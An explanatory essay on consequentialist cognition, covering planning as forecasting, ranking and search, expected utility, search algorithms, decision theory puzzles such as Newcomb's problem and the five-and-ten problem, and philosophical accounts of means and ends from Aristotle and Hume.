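# Consequentialist cognition: choosing actions by forecasting, ranking and searching for outcomes

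## What consequentialist cognition is

A system uses consequentialist cognition when it predicts where its possible actions would lead and takes one because it prefers the predicted result. For example, a traveller goes to the airport so that she will be in Oxford later in the day. She doesn't need to like airports, and if her meeting in Oxford is cancelled, she has no further reason to go. The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who popularised the name. His fullest statement of the idea is *Consequentialist cognition*, a page on Arbital, a wiki where he explained ideas about the safety of advanced AI. An older name for much the same thing is means-end reasoning.

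The procedure has four parts. The system forecasts what would follow from an action. Anything it uses to forecast is its world model, such as a timetable, a set of equations or a hunch about how the boss will react. It ranks the forecast outcomes from worse to better. It searches by generating several candidate actions or plans and comparing their forecasts. Then it outputs an action whose forecast ranked high. Any system that chooses this way, living or artificial, is a planner. It may choose a single act or a policy, which is a rule that says what to do in each situation.

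People rely on all four parts whenever they predict that someone will do X because he prefers Y. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that cares only about how many paperclips exist. It seems obvious that such a machine would make itself more intelligent if it could. Arbital lists the assumptions behind this inference. The machine can forecast what happens if it improves itself and what happens if it does not. It predicts more paperclips if it improves itself. It ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, and it performs the action that it predicts will lead to more of them. The list doesn't mention search separately, but the first assumption presupposes it, because the machine has to find an option before it can forecast the results.

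Each assumption can fail while the others hold, so an observer can't predict what an agent will do from its preferences alone. A machine with a poor model of its own workings might be unable to forecast usefully what would happen if it rewrote them. One with a better model might forecast that the rewrite would damage its preference for paperclips, and so decide against it. A third might never generate self-improvement as an option, and only ever adjust the wire feed. A fourth might compute everything correctly while some other mechanism controls its actions, much as a smoker can know where each choice leads and still smoke.

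A planner that knows for certain what each action leads to needs only a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. When forecasts are uncertain, as they usually are, the planner needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that it can compare actions by the probability-weighted average utility of their possible outcomes.

The search can run in either direction. In backward chaining, the planner starts from the outcome she wants and works out what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until she reaches something she can do now. To be in Oxford she must land nearby, to land she must board a plane, to board she must get to the airport, and there is a taxi outside. Yudkowsky reports a 1970 experiment by Döhl in which chimpanzees had to do something similar. Food lay in a locked transparent box, its key in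 a second transparent box, the key to that one in a third, and so on through five boxes. A second series of five led to nothing. Chimpanzees could learn to choose correctly between two keys, one for each series.

An earlier wording of the definition, still visible in the revision history on the discussion forum LessWrong, defined consequentialist cognition as reasoning backward from a desired outcome to select the steps towards it. The later wording treats backward chaining as one method among others, which seems right, because a chess program that plays moves forward and scores the positions it reaches is also choosing by forecast.

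### The name and the moral theory

"Consequentialism" was a term in moral philosophy long before it described a kind of cognition. The Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe coined it in her 1958 article "Modern Moral Philosophy", according to Women in Parenthesis' *Elizabeth Anscombe Consequentialism article for teachers* (2021). She used it for the view that people are as responsible for the effects they foresee as for those they intend, according to BLTC Research's *Consequentialism*. Philosophers now use the word for a family of theories about right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the best-known version as the claim that whether an act is morally right depends only on its consequences, or on those of something related to it, such as its motive or a general rule.

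Consequentialism in ethics is a claim about what people ought to do. Consequentialist cognition is a process that a system may or may not carry out, and it has no moral content. A burglar who studies a guard's rounds is planning, and so is a woman who works out how to catch her train, even if she thinks lying is wrong whatever follows from it. A convinced utilitarian may get through most of his morning without making a single forecast. The theory and the process can also differ in which consequences matter. On one version of the theory, rightness depends on what actually happens, including results that nobody could have foreseen, whereas a planner can use only what it foresees.

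Yudkowsky used the term at least as early as 2007, in his blog post *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, which refers to "consequentialist reasoning, backward chaining from goal to action". He seems to have chosen the word by analogy with the moral theory, which tells people to base their actions on consequences, because a planner actually does this.

### Other ways to arrive at an action

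A diner orders the lamb because it was good the last six times. He is using a cached action value, which is a stored score learned from how an action turned out before. He compares options, since the lamb scores higher than the fish, but he doesn't forecast how tonight's meal will turn out. If the cook left on Tuesday, the lamb's score stays the same until he has a bad plate of it.

A man returns a borrowed book because he said he would, without considering whether the owner still wants it. For him the act has intrinsic action value, meaning that it is worth doing for its own sake, whatever follows. Going to the airport because one likes airports would be another example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses promises to draw the same distinction in ethics. A classic utilitarian objects to breaking a promise only because of the effects on other people, not because someone promised.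 An opponent could reply that the man who returned the book does care about an outcome, a world in which he kept his word, and philosophers dispute whether that reply is fair.

A woman who moved house last month turns into her old street on the way home from work because the junction triggers the turn. This is a habit, a response to a situation that does not depend on the current value of its outcome. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021), a history of maze research, describes the general theory of behaviour that the psychologist Clark Hull built around such responses. In Hull's theory, each time a response relieves a need such as hunger, the link between the stimulus and the response grows stronger, until the stimulus can set off the response in an animal that is hardly hungry. Fixed rules work in a similar way, but without the learning. A clerk who sends back every unsigned form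 does so without forecasting or comparing outcomes.

Most human conduct mixes these. A second blog post, Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), argues that planning arrived late in evolution and served likings that already existed. An apple tastes good, so the brain plans how to get more apples. People also sing, dance and learn for the love of it. On this account, forecasting and search serve a ranking that did not come from a forecast, and the definition does not require it to.

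While circumstances stay the same, an observer may be unable to tell the planner from the others. The diner with his stored score and a diner who knows tonight's cook both order the lamb. They choose differently when the facts change and they hear about it before tasting the result. The planner can switch at once by making a new forecast, but the diner with the stored score won't switch until a bad dinner lowers it.

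### Pseudoconsequentialism

Some systems behave as if they were aiming at future outcomes, although they make no forecasts. Past consequences have shaped them, and the future resembles the past closely enough that their behavior looks like foresight. Yudkowsky calls this pseudoconsequentialism, and natural selection is his main example.

*Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* traces what happens when a male squirrel eats a nut. He digests it, stores some of the energy as fat, lives off the fat through the winter, mates in spring and fathers young that carry half his genes. No squirrel can picture that chain, but selection still favored eating nuts because squirrels that ate well left more descendants. Selection works through consequences that actually happened, while a planner imagines them before acting. This takes millions of years and an enormous number of dead animals, and it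 is useless for anything that changes quickly, such as where this year's nuts are.

The definition of consequentialist cognition concerns what a system computes, so good results alone do not make a system a planner. In the comments under the post, one reader objected that if reasoning just means responding to varied conditions in ways that aid survival, complexes of genes may reason as well as people do. Another replied that a falling brick obeys the laws of curved spacetime perfectly, yet nobody would make it a professor of physics. The brick conforms to those laws without using them to compute anything.

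The difference becomes visible when the environment changes. Selection gave people a desire for sex because, among their ancestors, sex led to children. People still desire sex when contraception prevents it from leading to children. A planner that wanted descendants and understood contraception would lose interest in such sex at once. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes a creature of this kind, which eats because it has worked out that it must eat to reproduce, and gives up sweets as soon as they threaten its fertility. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle. He argues that selection did not produce it partly because nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and partly because evolution modifies existing machinery and cannot redesign it all at once.

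Brains can be pseudoconsequentialist too. In reinforcement learning, a system repeats behaviour resembling what earned a reward before. Yudkowsky's example is a program that has learned to play Pong, a video game in which two paddles bat a ball across a screen. The program might have no model of what happens if the paddle moves up, and might just repeat moves that used to win.

Experiments partly support him. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained a network that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time. It appeared to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then shoot high. When the researchers mapped which parts of the picture affected its choices, they found that as the ball approached, the network used little except the position of its own paddle, and ignored even the ball. They attributed this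 to the game being fully deterministic. By contrast, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) obtained maps on which the ball and both paddles mattered, as one would expect of a competent player. Yet that player could no longer return the ball once they hid the opponent.

The likely reason is that the built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle's position reveals the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered the game so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the trained player, which if anything should make the game easier. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. A player trained with DQN, a method that learns a score for each possible action, fell from 19 to −15. One trained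 with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, fell from 18 to −15. A third, trained with IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, a drop within the margin of error.

These numbers show that the losing players relied on a cue that stopped working. They do not by themselves show that those players made no forecasts, because a planner whose world model had learned the same false connection would also have missed the ball. IMPALA's steady performance does not make it a planner either, since it also learns a policy from rewards and does not look ahead when it plays. We can tell that these programs do not plan because their design contains no step for predicting the results of a move, but we have no such design to check for animals.

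Yudkowsky's other example is a rat that has learned a maze, which he describes as executing a series of turns that led to food last time. Some rats do behave like that. In a 1907 experiment, John B. Watson and Harvey Carr trained rats to run down an alley to food and then shortened the alley. The rats ran at full speed past the food and into the end wall. Hull's opponent Edward Tolman held that rats also learn where things are and act on what they expect to find. Goodman describes a plus-shaped maze that can distinguish the two accounts. During training, a rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm. It can succeed by turning right or by heading for the food's location, and its behaviour looks the same either way. Then the experimenter starts it from the south. A rat with a fixed response turns right again and ends up in the east arm, while a rat that has learned the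 location turns left.

Some rats merely repeat their earlier turns, and others turn left. Which behavior is more common depends on how long the rats were trained, what they can see around the maze and how agitated they are. A rat that turns left is not necessarily planning, since it might just be drawn to a landmark near the food.

### One domain or many

A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a full planner. It forecasts the positions that could follow from each move, ranks them, and plays the move that comes out best. But it forecasts only what happens on the board. It has no representation of anything else, such as the prize money, and it would not unplug a rival's computer even if that would help it win, because it searches only sequences of legal moves.

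People can plan across domains. Arbital gives an example in which a good chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the tournament pays prize money, the money rents a car, and the car goes to a supermarket that has milk. Each link is easy, but planning the whole chain requires a world model that covers chess, money, cars and shops, and a search that can move between them. Yudkowsky treats this cross-domain planning as a central part of human intelligence. In 2007 he wrote that no other animal could imagine a chain as long and varied as the one from a squirrel's nut to its offspring. Natural selection crosses domains just as freely, but only through events that actually happen. Yudkowsky's warnings about advanced AI rest largely on machines acquiring the human ability to plan across domains.

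Skill changes what an observer can predict about a planner. Someone watching a far stronger chess player cannot predict the next move but can be confident that it will help the player win. An observer might describe a weak program as tending to advance its pawns. Yudkowsky argues that once play is well beyond the human level, no such description ever overrides the expectation that the move wins. A reader of his page raised the possibility of two superhuman programs with styles so distinct that an expert could tell them apart. Both can be true if style only decides between moves that win equally well, but then the forecast outcome does not fully determine the action, even for a very good planner.

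### Kinds of evidence

Other processes can imitate planning, so finding out whether a given system plans takes some work, and different kinds of evidence answer different questions. Philosophical argument can clarify what counts as an outcome, and so where planning ends and acting for the act's own sake begins, but it cannot establish which of them occurs in a particular mind. Theorems can show how much the pattern of a system's choices reveals about the process inside it. If engineers wrote the forecast and the search into a machine, it certainly plans, and one can ask how well it does so and what resources it needs. In a procedure called outcome devaluation, experimenters make an outcome less desirable to an animal or person and check whether the action that leads to it drops at once, before any relearning. Nobody writes a search into a trained neural network, so researchers have to look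 for forecasts inside it and test whether its choices depend on them. For minds that do not exist yet, there is only argument, and the question is whether a highly capable mind could do without planning.

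## Forecasting, ranking and searching, step by step

### The expected-utility rule

The standard rule for a planner with uncertain forecasts is to choose the action whose outcomes have the highest average utility, known as its expected utility. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, a survey of how machines can ration their thinking, give a formula that comes to this:

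EU(a) = Σₒ P(o if she does a) × U(o)

Here a is one of the actions open to the planner, and o is one of the outcomes that could follow. P(o if she does a) is her estimate of the probability that doing a leads to o. For each action, these probabilities add up to 1. U(o) is the utility of o, a number for how much she wants it. She multiplies the two numbers for each possible outcome, and the sign Σₒ means that she adds up the results. She then takes the action with the highest total. Her world model supplies P, her ranking supplies U, and her search determines which actions she calculates a total for.

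Suppose a woman can go to work by bus or by bicycle, and that she sees the morning like this:

| Outcome | Worth | Chance by bus | Chance by bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time and dry | 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| On time but soaked | 6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Late | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The bus comes to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0. The bicycle comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.4, so she cycles. If she gets a puncture and arrives late, that doesn't mean she chose badly. An irrational choice can also turn out well. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), a LessWrong primer, repeats a textbook example about King Carl of Sweden, who in 1700 attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own. An unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians, and he won. The attack was the right decision as things turned out, but it was irrational because he had no good reason to expect to win.

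### Why an order is not enough

Someone who knows only that she prefers A to B and B to C can't yet choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. If A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 0 to her, the toss averages 5, so she should take B. If B is worth only 1, her order of preference is the same, but she should take the toss.

The commuter has the same problem. Squaring her numbers gives 100, 36 and 0, which keeps the outcomes in order, but the bus now scores 70 and the bicycle 64.4, so she would take the bus. Doubling the original numbers and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and 5. The bus then scores 19 and the bicycle 19.8, so she still cycles. Utility in this sense is like temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but the larger of two temperature gaps is the same on both scales. Decision theorists call this an interval scale, and they call a bare ranking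 an ordinal scale.

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known account of where numbers like the 6 for being soaked could come from. They proposed four axioms, which crazy88 sets out in plain terms, for preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Completeness requires that for any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Independence requires that her preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third outcome at the same probability. If she prefers an apple to an orange, she also prefers a 55 per cent chance of the apple, with cholera otherwise, to a 55 per cent chance of the orange, with cholera otherwise. Continuity requires that if she prefers A to B to C, some probability p makes her indifferent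 between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if her preferences obey all four axioms, there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any two such functions can differ only in their zero and their unit.

Continuity makes it possible to measure how much the commuter values an outcome. She might have to choose between arriving soaked for certain and a lottery that gets her there on time and dry with probability p, and late otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and prefers to arrive soaked when p is close to 0, so continuity implies that she is indifferent at some p in between. If that p is 0.6, arriving soaked is worth 6 on a scale where arriving late is 0 and arriving on time and dry is 10.

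Independence then lets her replace the bicycle's 0.4 chance of a soaking with a 0.4 chance of that lottery, which adds 0.24 to the chance of being on time and dry and 0.16 to the chance of being late. The bicycle is therefore as good as a 0.74 chance of arriving on time and dry and otherwise arriving late, compared with a 0.7 chance of arriving on time and dry by bus.

The theorem seems to me to offer some guidance, though it is limited. The commuter stated one indifference, and the axioms then implied a choice between two options she had never compared. A common objection is that the theorem offers no guidance, because the agent has to state her preferences between lotteries before she gets any numbers, and by then she already knows what she would choose. I think this is half right, since the axioms don't determine which preference she should give up when several conflict.

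Such conflicts are common. In a problem due to Maurice Allais, people first choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. Then they choose between a 34 per cent chance of $24,000 and a 33 per cent chance of $27,000. Many take the certain $24,000 in the first case and the chance of $27,000 in the second. No utility function allows both choices. If U is utility and U($0) = 0, the first choice means U($24,000) is greater than 33/34 × U($27,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 makes 0.34 × U($24,000) greater than 0.33 × U($27,000), but the second choice requires the opposite. The statistician Leonard Savage thought that people who choose this way are making a mistake. Others who have thought hard about the case find the pattern reasonable.

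People who choose as Allais described may still be planning. They forecast what each option could bring and pick the forecast they like best, but they don't compare forecasts by their averages. A planner with no probabilities might choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Someone can also satisfy the expected-utility rule without planning. The reference article *Decision Theory* presents the rule as a standard for judging the results of decision procedures, and on that view a rational person need not calculate expected utilities or even have the concept.

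### When the facts change

Suppose the commuter starts a new role in which she meets clients as soon as she arrives, so that being soaked is worth only 1. The bicycle's score falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.4. The bus still scores 7.0, so she takes it that same morning, without having got wet once. She still prefers dry to soaked and soaked to late, but her choice reversed because the gaps in value between these outcomes changed.

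A colleague has the same commute and the same clients, but he chooses by cached action values, 7.4 for the bicycle and 7.0 for the bus. After each trip he moves the score a tenth of the way towards how the trip turned out, so his learning rate is 0.1:

new score = old score + 0.1 × (result − old score)

On the first morning he cycles. Cycling now brings him 5.4 on average, so if he keeps riding, his score for it will fall on average from 7.4 to 7.2 after one trip, 7.02 after two and 6.86 after three, which is below the bus's score. His actual score will vary more than this. A soaking on the first ride lowers it to 6.76, and he catches the bus the next day, while a dry ride raises it to 7.66. Either way, he can't switch until he has ridden at least once under the new conditions.

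Another colleague cycles for its own sake. If she values the ride itself as well as where it gets her, she keeps cycling as long as that added value is more than 1.6, the gap between 7.0 and 5.4. If she cycles because she vowed to, without weighing outcomes, changes in the value of those outcomes won't change her choice.

A change in the forecast works similarly. Some weeks later, the radio announces a strike, and no buses will run. Being soaked is still worth 1, but anyone who relies on the bus will now certainly be late, so the bus's total drops from 7.0 to 0. The planner cycles again. The man with the cached values hears the same announcement, but his scores change only after trips. The bus still scores 7.0 against 6.86 for cycling, so he waits at the stop. Being late lowers the bus's score to 6.3, and the next morning he cycles.

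He adapted after one bad morning this time because the shock was so large. How fast an agent adapts is therefore a poor guide to how it chooses, unless it switches before any bad result. The strike also fails to separate the planner from the woman who loves cycling, since both ride to work that day. To tell them apart, one has to change how much getting soaked matters to them. Experimenters who study animals and people use the same kind of change in outcome devaluation. Either test works only if the agent learns of the change, since a planner who missed the radio news would also go to the bus stop.

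### Searching for a plan

The commuter had two options and one step to plan, so she could work out every total. This soon becomes impossible as plans get longer. With 30 options at each step, there are 900 plans of two steps, 810,000 of four and 24.3 million of five. Uncertainty adds more branches. If each action could turn out in three ways, four steps give about 66 million possible histories. Chess played to the end has about 10^120. Exhaustive look-ahead checks every sequence, so it can't miss the best one if the world model is right, but it is practical only for small problems.

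Backward chaining saves work when the wanted outcome has few possible causes. The traveller to Oxford could do thousands of things this morning, but only a handful would get her there by the evening. If each event on the way has three possible causes, going four steps back gives 81 chains. The advantage disappears when too many outcomes would satisfy the goal. In chess, an enormous number of positions count as checkmate, and a player would have no idea which to work back from. Backward chaining can also settle too early on one outcome. A commuter who reasons back from "on time and dry" will pick the bus, which is more likely to achieve that, although on an ordinary day the bicycle is worth more once she counts all the possible outcomes.

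Pruning means dropping part of the search without looking at it. Suppose a chess player has found a move that guarantees her a position worth at least 5. She considers another move and sees that one of her opponent's replies would limit her to 3. She can drop that move at once, because the opponent will choose this reply or something even worse for her. This is alpha-beta pruning, and it never makes her final choice worse. How much work it saves depends on the order in which she looks at moves. With the best order, she needs to check only 1,799 of the 810,000 final positions to find the right move. Players also drop moves that merely look unpromising, which saves more work but can discard the best plan, such as one that begins by sacrificing a piece.

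A planner can also stop after a few steps and estimate how good the resulting position is, as chess players do when they count the pieces on each side. The estimate can be badly wrong if something decisive happens just after the search stops. For example, taking a pawn with the queen looks like a gain if the search ends there, even when the opponent can take the queen on the next move. The estimate is often learned, much like a cached action value, so most practical planners combine forecasts of the near future with stored scores for whatever comes later. A planner that doesn't look ahead at all chooses from stored scores alone, like the diner who orders his usual lamb.

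Estimates can guide the search as well as end it. A* is a standard algorithm for finding routes. When the goal is the fastest route, it adds the time a partial route has taken so far, g, to an estimate of the time remaining, h, and extends the partial route with the lowest sum. If one route has taken 12 minutes with an estimated 10 remaining, and another has taken 4 with an estimated 16 remaining, A* extends the second because its total is 20 minutes rather than 22. A greedy search uses only h, so it extends the first. Weighted A* falls between the two and multiplies h by a number w before adding it to g. With w = 2, the totals are 32 and 36, so it extends the first route.

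The economist Herbert Simon proposed a cruder way to save effort, called satisficing. The planner sets a standard in advance and stops at the first option that meets it. If the commuter will accept anything worth 7 and thinks of the bus first, she takes the bus without working out a total for the bicycle. She still chooses by forecast, but her choice depends on the order in which she thinks of the options, and no utility function over bus and bicycle outcomes represents that dependence.

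### Deciding what to think about

When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, it evaluated 200 million positions a second. Kasparov played almost as well while evaluating about three, so he must have been very good at choosing which positions to think about. That choice is itself a decision with benefits and drawbacks.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when James Matheson noticed that the theory of the value of information also applies to the results of computations, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling chess search in this way. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, turned it into a working method. They treated each step of search as a decision, just as an action in the world is. The planner has a default action, the one that looks best so far,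 and can either perform it or compute further. The net value of a computation is the expected improvement in the action the planner finally takes, minus the loss from the delay. In Schut and Wooldridge's summary, the ideal planner keeps doing whichever computation has the highest expected net value until none has a positive one, and then it acts.

The commuter can do this calculation. Being soaked is worth 1, the buses are running, and her default is the bus at 7.0. She has looked at the rain radar but hasn't worked out whether the rain will reach her road before she gets to the office, and she thinks the chances are even. If it stays dry, the bicycle is certain to get her there on time and dry. If it rains, she will be soaked with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2, which makes the bicycle worth 0.8. (Together, these give the same chances as in the table.) If she works it out,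 half the time she will learn that it stays dry and cycle, for 10, and half the time that it rains and take the bus, for 7. That averages 8.5, which is 1.5 more than her default, so she should work it out if the delay would lose her less than 1.5.

On the morning of the strike, the same thinking has no value because she will cycle whether or not it rains, even though she would learn just as much about the weather. Tuisov (2026) generalizes this point in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proving that a planner that always picks the most informative computation can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the benefit it could have had. The amount learned and the value of learning it coincide when the final task is to state probabilities, scored by a particular penalty for misplaced confidence (logarithmic loss), but they can differ when the task is to choose an action. He also shows that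 A*, weighted A* and greedy search all follow from one rule for valuing computations, given certain assumptions about how the estimates err.

The value of thinking about one option also depends on the other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a risky option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and a safer one is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with even chances in each case. The planner can find out either value, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from its result. If these are the only options, only the risky one is worth checking, because it would beat the safer one's average of 1.0 if it turned out to be worth 1.5. Checking the safer one wouldn't change the planner's choice, since even 0.25 beats the risky one's average of 0. If a third option is known to be worth 1.0, checking the safer option becomes the better use of effort, because the planner can take the third option if the safer one turns out to be worth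 only 0.25.

In theory, the planner should stop thinking when more thought is no longer worthwhile, but in practice it can't easily tell when that is. The usual shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last, an assumption Russell and Wefald admitted is untenable in general. Suppose the bus leads the bicycle by 1.6 and no single consideration could raise the bicycle's estimate by more than 1. No single step can change the decision, so a planner using the shortcut stops, even though two steps together might have changed it. Hay and colleagues prove that the shortcut can make a planner stop sooner than an ideal planner would, but never later.

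They also prove that the ideal planner takes, on average, no more steps than the value of knowing everything divided by the value lost per step. If complete knowledge would improve the choice by 2 and each step loses 0.1, the average is at most 20 steps. A particular decision can take more, because when the evidence keeps cancelling out, the planner can be back where it started after every second step, and continuing is still the right decision each time. It can therefore lose more value by thinking than the decision was worth.

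Despite the method's rough assumptions, Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello soundly beat an alpha-beta program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

Working out what to think about is also thinking, which creates a regress. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that this second problem is often harder than the original one. They propose looking for the best program that a given machine could run in a given environment, instead of the best action or train of thought, and call this bounded optimality. The designer does the optimising beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to justify each step. I find this the most sensible way out, but it means that a good agent may not be a planner. The best program for a slow machine in a predictable world might be a list of habits. Russell and Subramanian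 allow for this because they define an agent by what it does and deliberately leave open whether it thinks at all.

### The trouble with "if she does a"

The formula includes the chance of o if she does a, meaning the chance that o would happen if she intervened and did a. This can differ from how often o has accompanied a in the past. Suppose the office records show that nine in ten people who cycled arrived dry. The commuter would be wrong to put 0.9 into her sum, because people look out of the window before they choose and tend to cycle on fine days. The fact that someone cycled is therefore evidence of fine weather, but choosing to cycle today would not make rain any less likely.

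Philosophers disagree about which of these probabilities belongs in the rule. In causal decision theory, the planner counts only what her action would bring about, while in evidential decision theory she considers how good an outcome she would expect if she learned that she had taken the action. Both theories give the same answer about the bicycle because, once she knows what she saw from the window, her decision to cycle tells her nothing more about the rain.

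Evidential and causal planners choose differently in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An evidential planner calculates that taking one box brings 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and that taking both brings 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one. A causal planner reasons that the $1 million is already either in the box or not, and that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case, so she takes both. Both planners forecast, rank and search, agree about the boxes and the predictor, and prefer more money, so they differ only in what they count as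 the result of an action.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats such cases as part of a wider problem. The expected-utility rule assumes that the planner stands outside the world and can try out actions on it, like a person playing a video game. A real planner is part of the world and might predict its own choice. In the paper's simplest illustration, the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, then the probability that it takes the $5 is 0. To calculate what it would get by taking the $5, it has to divide by that probability, and the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

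An agent that reasons by logical proof can choose $5 over $10. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it could prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false, and the agent didn't take the $10. So the statement is true if it is provable, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves the statement, given enough time to search, and takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because its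 choice has made the statement true.

An agent that is slightly unsure what it will do can calculate the expected outcome of each action, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that the results may still not be sensible. Imagine an agent that always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go terribly because its circuits would be damaged, so it keeps turning left. Making the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns what actually follows, is a better remedy, but random trials can give the wrong forecast for deliberate acts. For example, a security guard might get away with a single unpredictable theft, but a guard with a settled disposition to steal would never be hired by an interviewer who could read his character.

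One proposal is to forecast the results of policies instead of single acts. Demski and Garrabrant give a card game as an example. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, so it looks like the best single act. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, an agent follows whatever policy would have seemed best beforehand. This works well in this game and in Newcomb's problem. But the agent must have foreseen every situation that could arise, which is impossible for a planner smaller than the world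 it lives in.

People easily choose the $10. Demski and Garrabrant worry that nobody can write down how people get this right, though they say they aren't worried that future machines will take the $5. A chess program never has this problem, because its model of the board doesn't include the program itself. But some planners have to reason about themselves, for example because others are predicting them or because they can change how they work. Such a planner still has to put a value on what would happen if it acted differently, and there is no agreed method for doing that.

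## Philosophical arguments about outcomes and acts done for their own sake

### Means and ends

Philosophers described the four-part process long before anyone built a machine to carry it out. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes his end as settled and asks how to reach it. If several means would work, he looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks how to bring that about, and keeps working backward until he reaches something he can do himself, which is where he starts acting. This procedure is backward chaining, and it includes a rule for when to stop. He gives up if he gets stuck, for example because he needs money and can't get any.

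The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason finds out what causes what, while desire, which he called passion, motivates action. In other words, people use reason to build a world model and rank outcomes by what they desire. Knowing that one thing causes another can't move a person who cares about neither, so Hume concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that doesn't exist or led someone to choose means that won't work. Otherwise, in his view, it isn't contrary to reason even for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to scratching his finger.

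Hume supported this division by describing what happens when a belief changes. A man longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and the longing stops when someone convinces him that it isn't. He is willing to do a chore because he thinks it will get him something he wants, and he loses all interest when he learns that it won't. The commuter went through both kinds of change, first when her new clients made getting soaked matter more and then when the strike stopped the buses. Hume thought that desires give way to new beliefs "without any opposition". Habits count against this as a claim about how people behave, because the woman who turns into her old street knows that she has moved.

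Modern philosophers have turned the link between ends and means into a norm, called means-end coherence. A person violates it if, at one and the same time, she

- intends an end E,
- believes that she will achieve E only if she now intends a means M, and
- does not intend M.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives cases that explain the careful wording. A woman who intends to go to Alaska can coherently refuse to fly, because she could go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth has to intend to use her instruments, but she needn't intend the pain she knows it will cause, since the tooth will come out whether she intends the pain or not. A new doctoral student needn't yet intend to hand in the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention in a few years. The philosopher Joseph Raz noted that, with so many conditions,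 people may rarely be in a position to be incoherent.

Means-end coherence demands much less than the expected-utility rule. It doesn't require assigning probabilities or comparing ends, and a person can always satisfy it by giving up an intention or a belief. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If the norm required him to intend the killing, it would seem to recommend murder. John Broome and others therefore read it as a norm he can also satisfy by dropping his ambition or revising his belief.

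The norm also does not restrict where an end comes from. A man who cares about his health more than anything else may still intend, out of habit, to have a cigarette, and correctly conclude by means-end reasoning that he must light it. Meeting the norm is therefore poor evidence that someone chose an end by comparing outcomes.

### Working out what the end is

Aristotle wrote that "We deliberate not about ends but about means". Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of a 1962 paper, *Deliberation is of Ends*. David Wiggins argued that Aristotle had meant something broader than means. Another translation of *The Nicomachean Ethics* has "what brings about ends" instead of the usual "means", and on Wiggins's reading this covers two relations. A thing can serve an end by causing it, as a cloak causes warmth, or by being part or all of it, as playing one bar is part of playing a sonata.

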